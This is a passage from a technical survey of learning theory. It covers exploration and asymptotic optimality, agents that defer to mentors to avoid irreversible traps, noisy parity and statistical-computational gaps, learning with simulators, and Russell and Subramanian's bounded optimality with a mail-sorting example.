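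The weak form is possible with geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that has a list of environments and acts as if the first one consistent with its history were the true one. The agent also explores at random, in bursts that become longer and rarer. It is not computable, and no deterministic computable agent can achieve the weak form, for the same reason that no computable predictor can be universal.

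Even the weak form can be impossible for agents that look further ahead as they age. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, half of an agent's weight on future rewards at age t lies beyond age 2t. A large reward may then become available only after the agent explores for as long as it has already lived, and an agent that did this repeatedly would lose too much.

Randomness makes the strong form achievable. An agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t explores about 14 times in the first million rounds and never stops exploring, yet its expected loss from exploring in each round shrinks to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq, which explores at random and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones,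 provided that it does not become ever more far-sighted. No computer can run Inq exactly, because its initial beliefs depend on Kolmogorov complexity.

### The curious cat

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated in a dangerous enough environment. The theorem assumes that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent's value close to 1. Under these assumptions, every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event remains accessible if the agent keeps encountering recognisable situations in which some fixed, computable plan would cause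 it with at least a certain probability. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only opportunities that recur in a positive fraction of rounds.

The proof generalises the two-button example. Suppose the agent has tried a plan seven times in a recurring situation and never tries it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the eighth try. In that environment, the agent would never discover this reward, and its gap would not shrink to zero because it would keep getting the true environment's lower rewards. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often. If a plan has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

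If destruction instead becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of capability to lose every means of destroying itself. This is an interpretation, not part of the proof, and it would not apply to a world that someone had made safe for the agent. The theorem also doesn't specify when the disaster would happen, so an agent could do well for a billion years first.

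### Whether Bayes-optimality is the better standard

A Bayesian agent may avoid this outcome because it can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts with probability 1/2 that the second action will never give 1, and discounts rewards by 10% per round. Trying the second action in the first round raises expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give 1 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from the first action. The agent therefore never tries the second action again, even though this environment has no traps and a failed try loses only one round's reward.

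AIXI can stop exploring in the same way, so it is not asymptotically optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can fix this. One example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly samples an environment from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. But in a dangerous world, the theorem then applies to the agent again. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

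Readers asked why the paper did not recommend Bayes-optimality instead. One author replied that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, so the standard alone does little to determine how much an agent will explore or learn. He agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety less badly than an asymptotically optimal one, but saw no assurance that it would get the balance right. A trusted "parent" who can steer the agent towards safer places to learn would therefore be useful even to a Bayesian agent.

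In the two-button example, changing the prior from 0.4 to 0.6 turns an agent that never presses the risky button into one that presses it immediately. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that the prior matters just as much for AIXI. Some priors that cover every computable environment make AIXI misbehave drastically, and it may never correct the bias because it does not explore enough.

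Another reader objected that the theorem concerns agents that take every computable possibility seriously, including a change in the laws of physics tomorrow, whereas people rule out such possibilities and so don't need to try everything. The author accepted that a good policy for the actual world exists, but replied that under more realistic uncertainty, agents must still choose between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. A third reader pointed out that some exploration is safe. For example, someone can try an unfamiliar dish without knowing whether they will like it, as long as they are confident that it isn't poisonous. An agent can explore this way only if it has some source of reliable knowledge about which mistakes are recoverable.

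### Assuming that mistakes can be undone

The most common way to restore a guarantee is to assume there are no traps, so the agent can always get back to a good position. If the risky button did no lasting damage, the agent would lose at most 0.5 in total by pressing it once, and would learn what it does. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that, with suitable discounting, Thompson sampling has vanishing average regret in environments that allow recovery.

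Without that assumption, even an agent that knows its environment perfectly can have regret that grows in proportion to time, because discounting makes it favor early rewards. With a discount of 10% per round, an option that gives a reward of 1 now and 0.45 in every later round has a discounted average reward of 0.505. The agent prefers it to a steady 0.5, and so gets 0.05 less in every later round than the steady option would have given.

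Resets are another solution. Suppose someone restores the two buttons after every 100 rounds. An agent that presses the risky button at the start loses 50 in the first episode if it is in the bad world, and can then avoid the button. Over 1,000 episodes, that loss averages 0.0005 per round. This assumes that no damage outlasts the reset, which may be true of a simulator but not of surgery.

Some definitions of regret compare policies only from the agent's current position, so, like asymptotic optimality, they don't count past mistakes. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret in this sense, for sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

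A designer can also give the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of forbidden actions or a policy known to be safe. An agent that knows the first button is safe can guarantee itself a reward of 0.5 per round by pressing it, but this knowledge does not help it decide whether to press the second.

### Asking someone who knows

In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy gives the agent an advisor. In each round, the agent either acts or lets the advisor act and watches what happens. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have at least some minimum probability of taking an action that is best in the long run. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* describes an earlier version that required the best action to be the advisor's most likely choice.

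The algorithm repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

This solves the two-button problem. Suppose the advisor presses the risky button with probability at least 5% per round in the good world and never presses it in the bad world. The agent delegates up to 270 times. In the good world, the chance that the advisor never presses the risky button in 270 rounds is less than one in a million, so if that happens, the agent can settle for the safe button. Over a million rounds, the agent's expected regret is at most about 10 in the good world and zero in the bad one.

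Kosoy's general theorem covers a finite number of hypotheses, each a Markov decision process (an environment whose next state depends only on the current state and action) with finitely many states. If the agent plans 16 times further ahead, the bound on its regret per round halves and the bound on the number of delegations doubles. The bounds are loose. With ten hypotheses, two actions, a 5% advisor and an unspecified constant set to 1, the regret bound drops below 0.1 per round only if the agent looks about 500 billion rounds ahead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the result in *New paper* (2019) and acknowledged that such models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

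The condition on the advisor can also be hard to meet. If a disaster can happen in any round until someone prevents it, every delay destroys some long-term value. An advisor then meets the condition only if it already knows the best way to prevent the disaster.

Cohen and colleagues assume less about the helper and prove a weaker guarantee. Their agent, Mentee, defers to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In any computable environment, its value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and its probability of deferring goes to zero, again provided that it does not become ever more far-sighted. But if the mentor never presses the risky button, Mentee is guaranteed only 0.5 per round. It may also still fall into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

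Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, two other exploring agents and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. This is encouraging, but the world was very simple and the mentor already had the most important information about it.

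An agent that can ask a mentor for help may never become independent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also prove that an algorithm can avoid both when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense.

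In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that must also earn reward and may never see the same state twice. They assume that an action the mentor recommends in one state is nearly as good in similar states. The agent asks for help unless it has seen the mentor take its intended action in a similar enough state. Its average regret compared with the mentor and the fraction of rounds in which it asks for help both go to zero.

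How quickly that fraction falls depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. In their bound for avoiding catastrophe, the number of requests over T rounds grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, this gives about 32,000 requests in a million rounds for one dimension and about 530,000 for ten. With ten dimensions, the bound falls to one request in ten rounds only when T reaches 10²².

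## When are there enough data but not enough computation?

More computation could not have helped the agent with the two buttons, because only a risky press would reveal which world it was in. A learner can also have the opposite problem, where its data determine the right answer but finding that answer would take too long.

### Which of 100 bits matter?

Suppose every battery has a 100-bit code, and a test labels the battery 0 or 1. The label is 1 if the code has an odd number of ones in a fixed but unknown subset of the 100 positions, and 0 otherwise. Such a rule is called a parity function. Each subset gives a different rule, so the hypothesis class has 2¹⁰⁰ members, or about 10³⁰.

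A learner needs few examples to choose among them. As with the 16 battery rules, the chance that some rule with an error above ε fits all m random examples is at most the number of rules times (1 − ε)^m. For a class H with |H| members, this is below |H|·e^(−εm), and so at most δ when

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this gives (69.3 + 4.6)/0.05, or 1,479 examples. With 99% confidence, any parity function that fits all of them has an error of at most 5%.

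The formula leaves out the time it takes to find such a function. A computer that tried 10¹² members of the class per second would need about 40 billion years to try them all. But parity functions have a shortcut. If we add two codes bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and add their labels the same way, we get a new code with its correct label. With four-bit codes, suppose 1100 has label 1 and 0100 has label 0. Their sum, 1000, must have label 1, so the first position belongs to the subset.

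Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations, combines examples like this until it has determined every position. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives the method's running time as on the order of md² steps for m examples of d bits. The method needs about a million steps to determine all 100 positions from 100 independent examples, and only about 15 million if it uses all 1,479 examples.

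For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces ln|H|. It is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way, and for these parity functions it is 100. Every pattern of labels on the 100 codes that contain a single 1 matches exactly one subset, so the class can produce all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. It cannot produce all 2¹⁰¹ patterns on any 101 codes, because it has only 2¹⁰⁰ members.

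The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows why the VC dimension matters. Of the 2^m possible ways to label m cases, a class of VC dimension d allows a number that grows no faster than m^d. The battery rules, with d = 1, allow only 1,001 label patterns on 1,000 batteries of different ages. When a class allows so few patterns, a bad rule is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck. But the VC dimension measures only how much data a learner needs. It stays at 100 when some labels are wrong, even though the shortcut then fails.

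### When some labels are wrong

Suppose the codes are uniformly random and the test reports each label wrongly with probability 25%. The true parity function then agrees with about 75% of the labels, and every other parity function agrees with about 50%. By a standard bound on sampling error, a learner still needs only about 2,400 examples to be 99% certain that the true function fits best.

Elimination breaks down because adding labels also adds their errors. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2018; first published in 2000) shows that the sum of s labels with error rate η is correct with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s/2. At 25% noise, the sum of two labels is correct 62.5% of the time, and the sum of ten only 50.05%. Elimination typically adds about 50 labels to settle one position. The result is then more accurate than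 a coin flip by less than 10⁻¹⁵, and detecting such a small advantage would take more than 10³⁰ repetitions.

A learner could instead pick 100 examples, assume that all their labels are correct, solve for the subset and check the answer on the other examples. The labels are all correct with probability 0.75¹⁰⁰, so this takes about 3 trillion attempts of a million steps each. A computer that performs 10¹² steps per second would finish in about five weeks, so noisy parity on 100 bits is feasible. But the running time grows quickly with the number of bits, as these rough figures show.

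| Bits | Examples that suffice with 25% noise | Time without noise | Time with 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,400 | 1 microsecond | 5 weeks |
| 150 | 3,500 | 3 microseconds | 600,000 years |
| 200 | 4,600 | 8 microseconds | 2.5 trillion years |

Blum and colleagues found a faster method for large problems, which spends data to save time. For 100 bits, it could work as follows:

1. Collect about 134 million examples and group them by their last 25 bits.
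2. In each group, add one example to all the others and discard it. The last 25 bits of the remaining codes are now all 0.
3. Do the same with the next two blocks of 25 bits. The remaining codes have ones only in their first 25 positions, and each is the sum of just eight original examples.
4. Look for the code 1000…0, which turns up about 63% of the time. Its label shows whether the first position belongs to the subset, and is correct with probability 50.2%.
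5. Repeat with fresh examples about a million times and take a majority vote.

In this plain form, the method uses more than 100 trillion examples, although 2,400 contain enough information. For n bits, its running time and number of examples are both 2^O(n/log n), which grows more slowly than 2ⁿ but faster than any polynomial. In *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026) describe a 2005 variant that needs only slightly more than n examples but takes 2^O(n/log log n) time. They report that nobody has improved on either result in more than 20 years.

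Less noise makes the problem easier, but it may still be hard. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) notes a widely held conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists even when the error rate is as low as about 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 bits. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still lists the noisy problem as open.

Statisticians call this situation a statistical-computational gap. Below one threshold, the data do not determine the answer, so no method can work. Above a higher threshold, a known polynomial-time method works. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls the region between them the "hard" regime, where the data determine the answer but no known polynomial-time algorithm finds it. A new algorithm can lower the upper threshold.

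### Learners that see only averages

Some lower bounds can be proved without relying on an unproved conjecture, but they apply only to restricted learners. In the statistical query model, a learner can ask for averages, such as how often the first bit equals the label, but can't see individual examples. It gets each answer to within a stated tolerance. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all codes, so these averages reveal almost nothing about which one is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the resulting theorem that, to learn parities, the learner must either ask exponentially many questions or get exponentially precise answers.

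This theorem covers parity functions without noise, which elimination learns in a microsecond. The difficulty therefore comes from the restriction to averages. That restriction still matters in practice because gradient descent also works largely through averages over the data. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that polynomially many steps of gradient descent on the full data set are not enough to learn every function that a modest neural network can represent, because those functions include parities. Most of the functions may still be easy to learn.

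Richer labels can remove the obstacle. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a simplified one-layer transformer trains on intermediate results as well as the final label. The intermediate results are the parity of the first relevant bit, of the first two, and so on. Each result differs from the previous one by a single bit of the code, so a learner can find that bit by comparing the difference with each of the 100 positions. Finding the whole subset takes at most 10,000 comparisons. The paper proves that the transformer can learn the parity this way and then produce the answer without writing out the steps.

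Kothari and colleagues give another example of a lower bound that holds for one family of algorithms but not for all algorithms. They study how to certify that no parity function fits a set of random labels much better than chance. For one version of this problem, they prove that the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful family of optimisation methods, needs resources that usually mean exponential time. Their own algorithm solves the same version in 2^O(n/log n) time, which is less than exponential.

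### Changing the form of the answer

Sometimes the search is hard only because the learner must give its answer in a particular form. A proper learner must output a member of the hypothesis class, while an improper learner may output any rule it can evaluate quickly.

Suppose technicians record 100 yes-or-no features of each battery, and a battery is faulty if it meets at least one of three conditions. Each condition is a list of features that must be present or absent, such as "old and not refrigerated". Such a rule is called a 3-term DNF formula. Each of the three conditions can require, forbid or ignore each of the 100 features, so there are 3³⁰⁰ formulas. By the earlier bound, 6,684 examples are enough for 5% error with 99% confidence.

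Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in 1988 that no polynomial-time algorithm can properly learn these formulas unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. The proof turns graph colouring into a learning problem in which each node of the graph has its own feature. Each node yields a faulty battery that lacks only that node's feature, and each pair of linked nodes yields a sound battery that lacks only those two nodes' features.

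If the nodes can be coloured with three colours so that linked nodes differ, some 3-term formula fits all these examples. The formula has one condition for each colour, which requires the features of all nodes that do not have that colour. A node's battery then meets the condition for its own colour. A linked pair's battery meets none of the conditions, because it could meet one only if both nodes had the same colour. Conversely, any 3-term formula that fits the examples gives a valid colouring. A fast proper learner could therefore solve the colouring problem, which is NP-complete.

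An improper learner avoids this search by using 3-CNF formulas. A 3-CNF formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, each requiring at least one of up to three facts, such as "old or swollen or leaking". Any 3-term DNF formula can be rewritten this way, with one clause for each way of picking one fact from each condition. With 100 features, there are about 1.3 million possible clauses. The learner starts with all of them and deletes every clause that some faulty battery in the sample violates, so the remaining list accepts every faulty battery in the sample. The list also rejects every sound battery, because the learner never deletes a clause of the true rule.

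The improper learner has an easier search but needs more data. The larger class has about 2^(1.3 million) members, so the same bound requires about 18 million examples instead of 6,684. Checking every clause against every example takes about 25 trillion checks, or 25 seconds at 10¹² per second. For a warehouse with only 10,000 batteries, the search is fast, but the bound doesn't guarantee 5% error.

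### Hardness proofs from cryptography

Changing the form of the answer does not always help, which can be proved using cryptography. Suppose a generator uses a secret 256-bit key to assign a label to every code, and no fast program can distinguish its labels from coin flips. The possible keys define at most 2²⁵⁶ functions, so 3,642 examples are enough for 5% error.

If a fast learner reached that error, anyone could use it to break the generator by training it on 3,642 labelled codes and testing it on 100 new ones. It would predict about 95 labels correctly if they came from the generator, and about 50 if they came from coin flips. So if the generator is secure, no fast learner exists for this class, whatever form its output takes.

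The hardness of noisy parity can serve as the starting assumption in the same way. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) shows that if a fast learner existed for a different problem, it could be run on regrouped noisy parity examples and the hidden subset could be recovered from its output. So no such learner exists unless noisy parity is easy. Cryptographers also use noisy parity directly, for example in encryption and message authentication.

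None of these assumptions has been proved. If P equalled NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions also had a polynomial-time algorithm, all of them would be false. Researchers trust them mostly because long efforts to find an attack have failed, and that confidence can change. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, which underlie newer encryption standards. According to its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), one paper contains a quantum algorithm that asymptotically beats earlier methods on some of these problems. Anthropic said this result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

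The new algorithm is faster only for keys far larger than those in use. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), independent researchers say the attack would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. An attack can therefore weaken an asymptotic assumption without making any key in use less safe. Conversely, five weeks of computing solves the 100-bit parity problem even if no polynomial-time method exists. *High-Dimensional Statistics* recommends reading hardness results critically, because some rest on weaker conjectures than others and some "hard" problems become feasible with a slightly larger computing budget.

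### When exploration is harder than prediction

A learner that acts must also collect its own data. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, ask whether collecting data can add computational difficulty. They study environments with a few hidden states, where the agent sees only a rich observation such as a camera image. Each observation determines the hidden state, but the agent does not know the function that maps observations to states.

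In the prediction task, a learner receives labeled observations. The average label depends only on the hidden state, and the learner must predict it for new observations. In the exploration task, an agent receives no rewards and must find a set of policies that reaches every hidden state about as often as any policy could.

The simplest example has two-step episodes. The hidden state is a random bit b. The agent sees a random code and a noisy bit, which is the sum modulo 2 of b, the code's parity on a secret subset, and a random error. It also sees an encrypted copy of b, so the observation determines the state but does not help anyone who lacks the secret. The agent then chooses action 0 or 1, and the next hidden state is b plus the action, modulo 2. To reach state 0 with certainty, the agent must choose the action equal to b, so it has to decode the observation.

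Suppose the random error is 0 with probability 1/2 + δ. In the prediction task, the learner also gets a label that equals b with probability 1/2 + ε. Adding the label to the noisy bit cancels b and leaves an ordinary noisy parity example, correct with probability 1/2 + 2δε. The exploring agent has no label, so it can cancel b only by adding the two observations from the same episode and correcting for its own action. This combines two errors, so the resulting parity example is correct with probability only 1/2 + 2δ². With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.25, the predictor's examples are correct 50.5% of the time and the explorer's 50.02% of the time.

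Golowich and colleagues show that exploration is computationally harder than prediction, assuming that the time needed to learn noisy parity grows faster than any power of 1/δ. The two-step example proves this only for a strict version of the task, because random actions already reach each state half the time. A more complex construction with longer episodes covers the usual version. For any constant C, it gives a family of environments in which exploration takes at least (H·A·S·log|Φ|)^C times as long as prediction, where H is the episode length, A the number of actions, S the number of hidden states and Φ the class of decoding functions.

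This factor is polynomial, though its degree can be as high as we like. The theorem covers only specially constructed families of environments and assumes that the prediction data could have come from an environment in the same family. It does not show that maximising reward is harder than prediction.

Golowich and colleagues prove that, if strong pseudorandom permutations exist, there are environments in which a reward-seeking agent cannot learn efficiently even if it can call a subroutine that solves prediction problems, unless the subroutine is exponentially accurate. Every fixed sequence of actions in these environments leads to the same distribution of hidden states, so the agent has no efficient way to create labels worth predicting. The result shows that a good predictor may not be enough to find a good policy. It doesn't show which task is harder, because prediction is also intractable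 in these environments.

The gap disappears in several common cases. If the agent has data that cover everything any policy could reach, learning a good policy reduces to prediction. The same is true if episodes last one step or if actions have deterministic effects. When none of these conditions holds, success on labelled data is weak evidence that an agent can learn by exploring.

### Inputs from an unknown but fast process

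So far, limits on computation have only made learning harder. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that limiting the environment's computation can make it easier. The battery rules for all months illustrate the problem it addresses. A learner needs only 90 examples if batteries arrive independently, but an adversary who chooses each battery can force a loss of at least half a point per round. Most real data fit neither description, because today's inputs depend on yesterday's but nobody chooses them to cause mistakes.

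Voitovych and colleagues assume that an unknown program generates T inputs within p(T) steps, where p is a known polynomial. The inputs can depend on one another in any way. A fixed rule from the hypothesis class labels them, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. For any class of VC dimension d, one algorithm handles every such process. Up to a constant factor, its expected regret is at most

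d log T + d·K²·2^K,

where K is the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of the process, meaning the length of the shortest program that generates its inputs fast enough. The running time is poly(T^d, p(T)), a polynomial in T^d and p(T), provided that the algorithm can call a subroutine that finds a rule in the class that fits given examples.

The algorithm works in three stages:

1. It draws about T simulated inputs from a universal simulator, which in effect runs randomly chosen programs for a limited time and favours short ones.
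2. It lists every pattern of labels that the class allows on the simulated inputs, and trains a predictor on each pattern.
3. It treats these predictors as experts on the real inputs, and shrinks the weight of each one that makes a mistake.

One of the patterns matches the true rule, so the predictor trained on it rarely errs on simulated inputs. The universal simulator gives every sequence at least 1/(K²·2^K) of its true probability, up to a constant factor. The predictor therefore errs at most about K²·2^K times as often on real inputs as on simulated ones.

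The learner doesn't have to predict the inputs. Even if a cryptographic generator chose each battery's age, so that no feasible method could guess the next one, the algorithm would still learn when batteries go flat.

Fixing the VC dimension keeps the second stage manageable. On 1,000 simulated inputs, a class of VC dimension 1 allows at most 1,001 patterns, while a class of VC dimension 10 may allow about 10²³, and the parity functions on 100 bits could produce up to 10³⁰. Voitovych and colleagues prove that learners that can only draw whole simulated sequences and call a fitting subroutine cannot avoid some exponential dependence on d.

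The factor 2^K also makes the bound large. If the shortest suitable program has 20 bits, K²·2^K is about 420 million, so the bound gives no information until the learner has seen hundreds of millions of inputs. For 100 bits it is about 10³⁴. Voitovych and colleagues compare the algorithm to Levin's search, whose running time is exponential in the length of an unknown program. A learner with unlimited computation again needs far less data. They mention a second algorithm whose regret is only of order d log T + dK, but whose running time is exponential in T. For a 100-bit process with d = 1 and 1,000 rounds, that regret is about 110, up to a constant factor.

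### Why the labels must be fixed

The guarantee requires that the labelling rule be fixed before the process draws the inputs. Suppose each battery's age lies in the middle of a range, and a coin toss decides which half of the range the next age comes from. A rule fixed in advance is easy to learn here, because each toss has an even chance of picking the half that doesn't contain the true threshold, and all later batteries then have the same label.

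Now suppose the coin toss also sets the current battery's label, so that the threshold always lies in the half that supplies the next age. Some threshold fits all the labels, but even a learner that knows the process perfectly can only guess each label, so its expected regret is at least T/2.

The true rule must also belong to the hypothesis class. Agnostic learning drops that assumption and aims to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class. Voitovych and colleagues prove that this is impossible for thresholds if the learner can draw only a finite number N of whole sequences, even from the true process. They divide the range of ages into N bands and prepare one random sequence of narrowing ages in each. The process picks one band at random. The fixed labelling follows a different threshold in each band, so no single threshold fits all of them, but one always fits the sequence that occurs.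 With probability at least 1/4, none of the learner's N samples comes from that band, and the learner has to guess every label. Its expected regret is therefore at least T/8.

### What conditional sampling adds

A conditional simulator lets the learner sample possible continuations of the inputs it has already seen. In each round, the learner draws many such continuations and gives them coin-flip labels. It then compares how well the best rule in the class could do if the current label were 0 and if it were 1, and uses the difference to set its prediction. With an exact simulator, the two kinds of access give the following results, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

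| Labels | Whole sequences only | Continuations of a history |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a rule in the class | Regret d; time exponential in d in the worst case | Regret √(dT); polynomial time |
| Follow some other fixed rule | Regret proportional to T in the worst case | Regret √(dT); polynomial time |

If the simulator is only approximate, the regret becomes √(dT(1 + D)), where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the simulator's distribution is from the true one. Conditional sampling also allows labels to depend on past inputs and predictions, but not on future inputs.

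These advantages do not extend to every fast process. An efficient method for continuing a history from the universal simulator could predict the output of pseudorandom generators, so no such method exists under standard cryptographic assumptions. More structure in the environment can solve this problem. One example is a linear dynamical system, in which each state is a fixed linear function of the previous one plus random noise. Voitovych and colleagues show that a learner can simulate all stable systems of this kind at once and continue any history in polynomial time. Its regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, even for systems whose parameters are hard to estimate.

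All these running times count each call to the fitting subroutine as one step. For battery rules, the subroutine only has to sort the batteries by age, and for parity functions without noise it can use Gaussian elimination. But agnostic learning needs a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled data. For parity functions that problem is NP-hard, so this method would not give a polynomial-time learner even with a perfect conditional simulator, unless P equals NP.

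## What standard can an agent with a fixed machine meet?

An agent has to act when its time runs out, even if it could not solve the problem. Hardness results describe how running time grows with the size of a problem, but a working agent runs on one machine with a fixed speed and memory. Some programs for that machine do better than others, even if none finds the right answer. An agent meets the standard of bounded optimality if it runs the best of these programs.

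### Four notions of rationality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian compare four properties that a designer might want an agent to have.

Perfect rationality means always taking the action with the highest expected utility, given the information received so far. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The agent may be wrong about the world, but it must choose without delay. No physical machine can meet this standard outside trivial environments.

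An agent is calculatively rational if it eventually returns the action that was right when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game meets this standard. Russell and Subramanian say that such a program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. At three minutes per move, that is about 6 × 10⁴⁴ years, so the program would lose on time in every game.

An agent has metalevel rationality if, for each decision, it carries out the computation that leads to the best result after allowing for the time the computation takes. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality. A chess program that met this standard would examine exactly those positions that lead to the best move it can find in the time available. But working out which positions to examine also takes time, and can be harder than choosing a move.

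Bounded optimality asks only that the agent's program do as well as any program can on the given machine, in the given environments.

### Why the choice is among programs

The first two notions set a standard for actions and the third sets one for deliberations, but none of them requires that a program could meet it. A designer controls only the program, which generates both the actions and the deliberations. Russell and Subramanian call a pattern of behaviour feasible on a machine if some program running on that machine produces every action at the right moment. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, which only requires the answer to arrive eventually. The exhaustive chess program eventually computes the best moves, but perfect play under tournament rules is not feasible on its machine.

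Let M be the machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and **E** a set of environments with a probability for each. Let V(l, M, **E**) be the expected utility when M runs program l. A bounded-optimal program is then

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L_M.

Thinking time needs no separate penalty here, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. A best program must exist, since a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell says he wanted a definition of intelligence that was certain to have a solution. The best program may still be hard to find. A memory of 8 megabytes has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits.

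Limiting the choice to feasible programs can change which behaviour counts as rational. Suppose two players with unlimited computation play the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are finite automata. These are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, which limits their memory but not their speed. If the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the players mostly cooperate.

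### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian prove that bounded-optimal programs can be built for one simple kind of machine, and use mail sorting as their example. The machine scans the zip code on a letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It has several recognition networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished, or sends the current letter to a reject bin if none has.

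Suppose there are two networks. The fast one takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, and the slow one takes 4 seconds and is right 97% of the time. A correctly sorted letter scores 1 and any other outcome scores 0.

If the next letter's arrival time is known in advance, the best program is the most accurate single network that fits. If there is no deadline but each second carries a penalty, the best program is again a single network, the one with the highest accuracy minus the penalty. At a penalty of 0.10 per second, the slow network scores 0.57 and the fast one 0.50. At 0.15 per second, the slow network scores 0.37 and the fast one 0.45.

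An unknown deadline changes the answer. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds.

| Program | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.9 × 0.60 | 0.540 |
| Slow network only | 0.6 × 0.97 | 0.582 |
| Slow, then fast | 0.6 × 0.97 | 0.582 |
| Fast, then slow | 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.97 | 0.725 |

Running the fast network first delays the slow one by a second, but it provides an answer to fall back on.

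The same calculation works for longer lists. Adding a more accurate network to the end of a list raises the score by the gain in accuracy times the probability that the network finishes before the deadline. Here that is 0.37 × 0.5, or 0.185, which raises the score from 0.540 to 0.725. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm uses this rule to fill in a table that gives, for each network and each possible finishing time, the best list that ends with that network at that time. With 40 networks that take 1, 2, 3, ..., 40 seconds, there are about a trillion lists in order of accuracy, but filling in the table takes only about 1.3 million steps.

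The simulated sorter had 40 such networks, whose accuracy rose with running time from 59% after 1 second to 97% after 4. Letters arrived at random. Both the optimal list and the best single network performed best at about six letters a minute, where the list did about 7% better than the single network. Its advantage grew when arrival times became more variable. The gain is modest and the accuracy curve was assumed, but both programs ran on the same machine and sorted the same letters.

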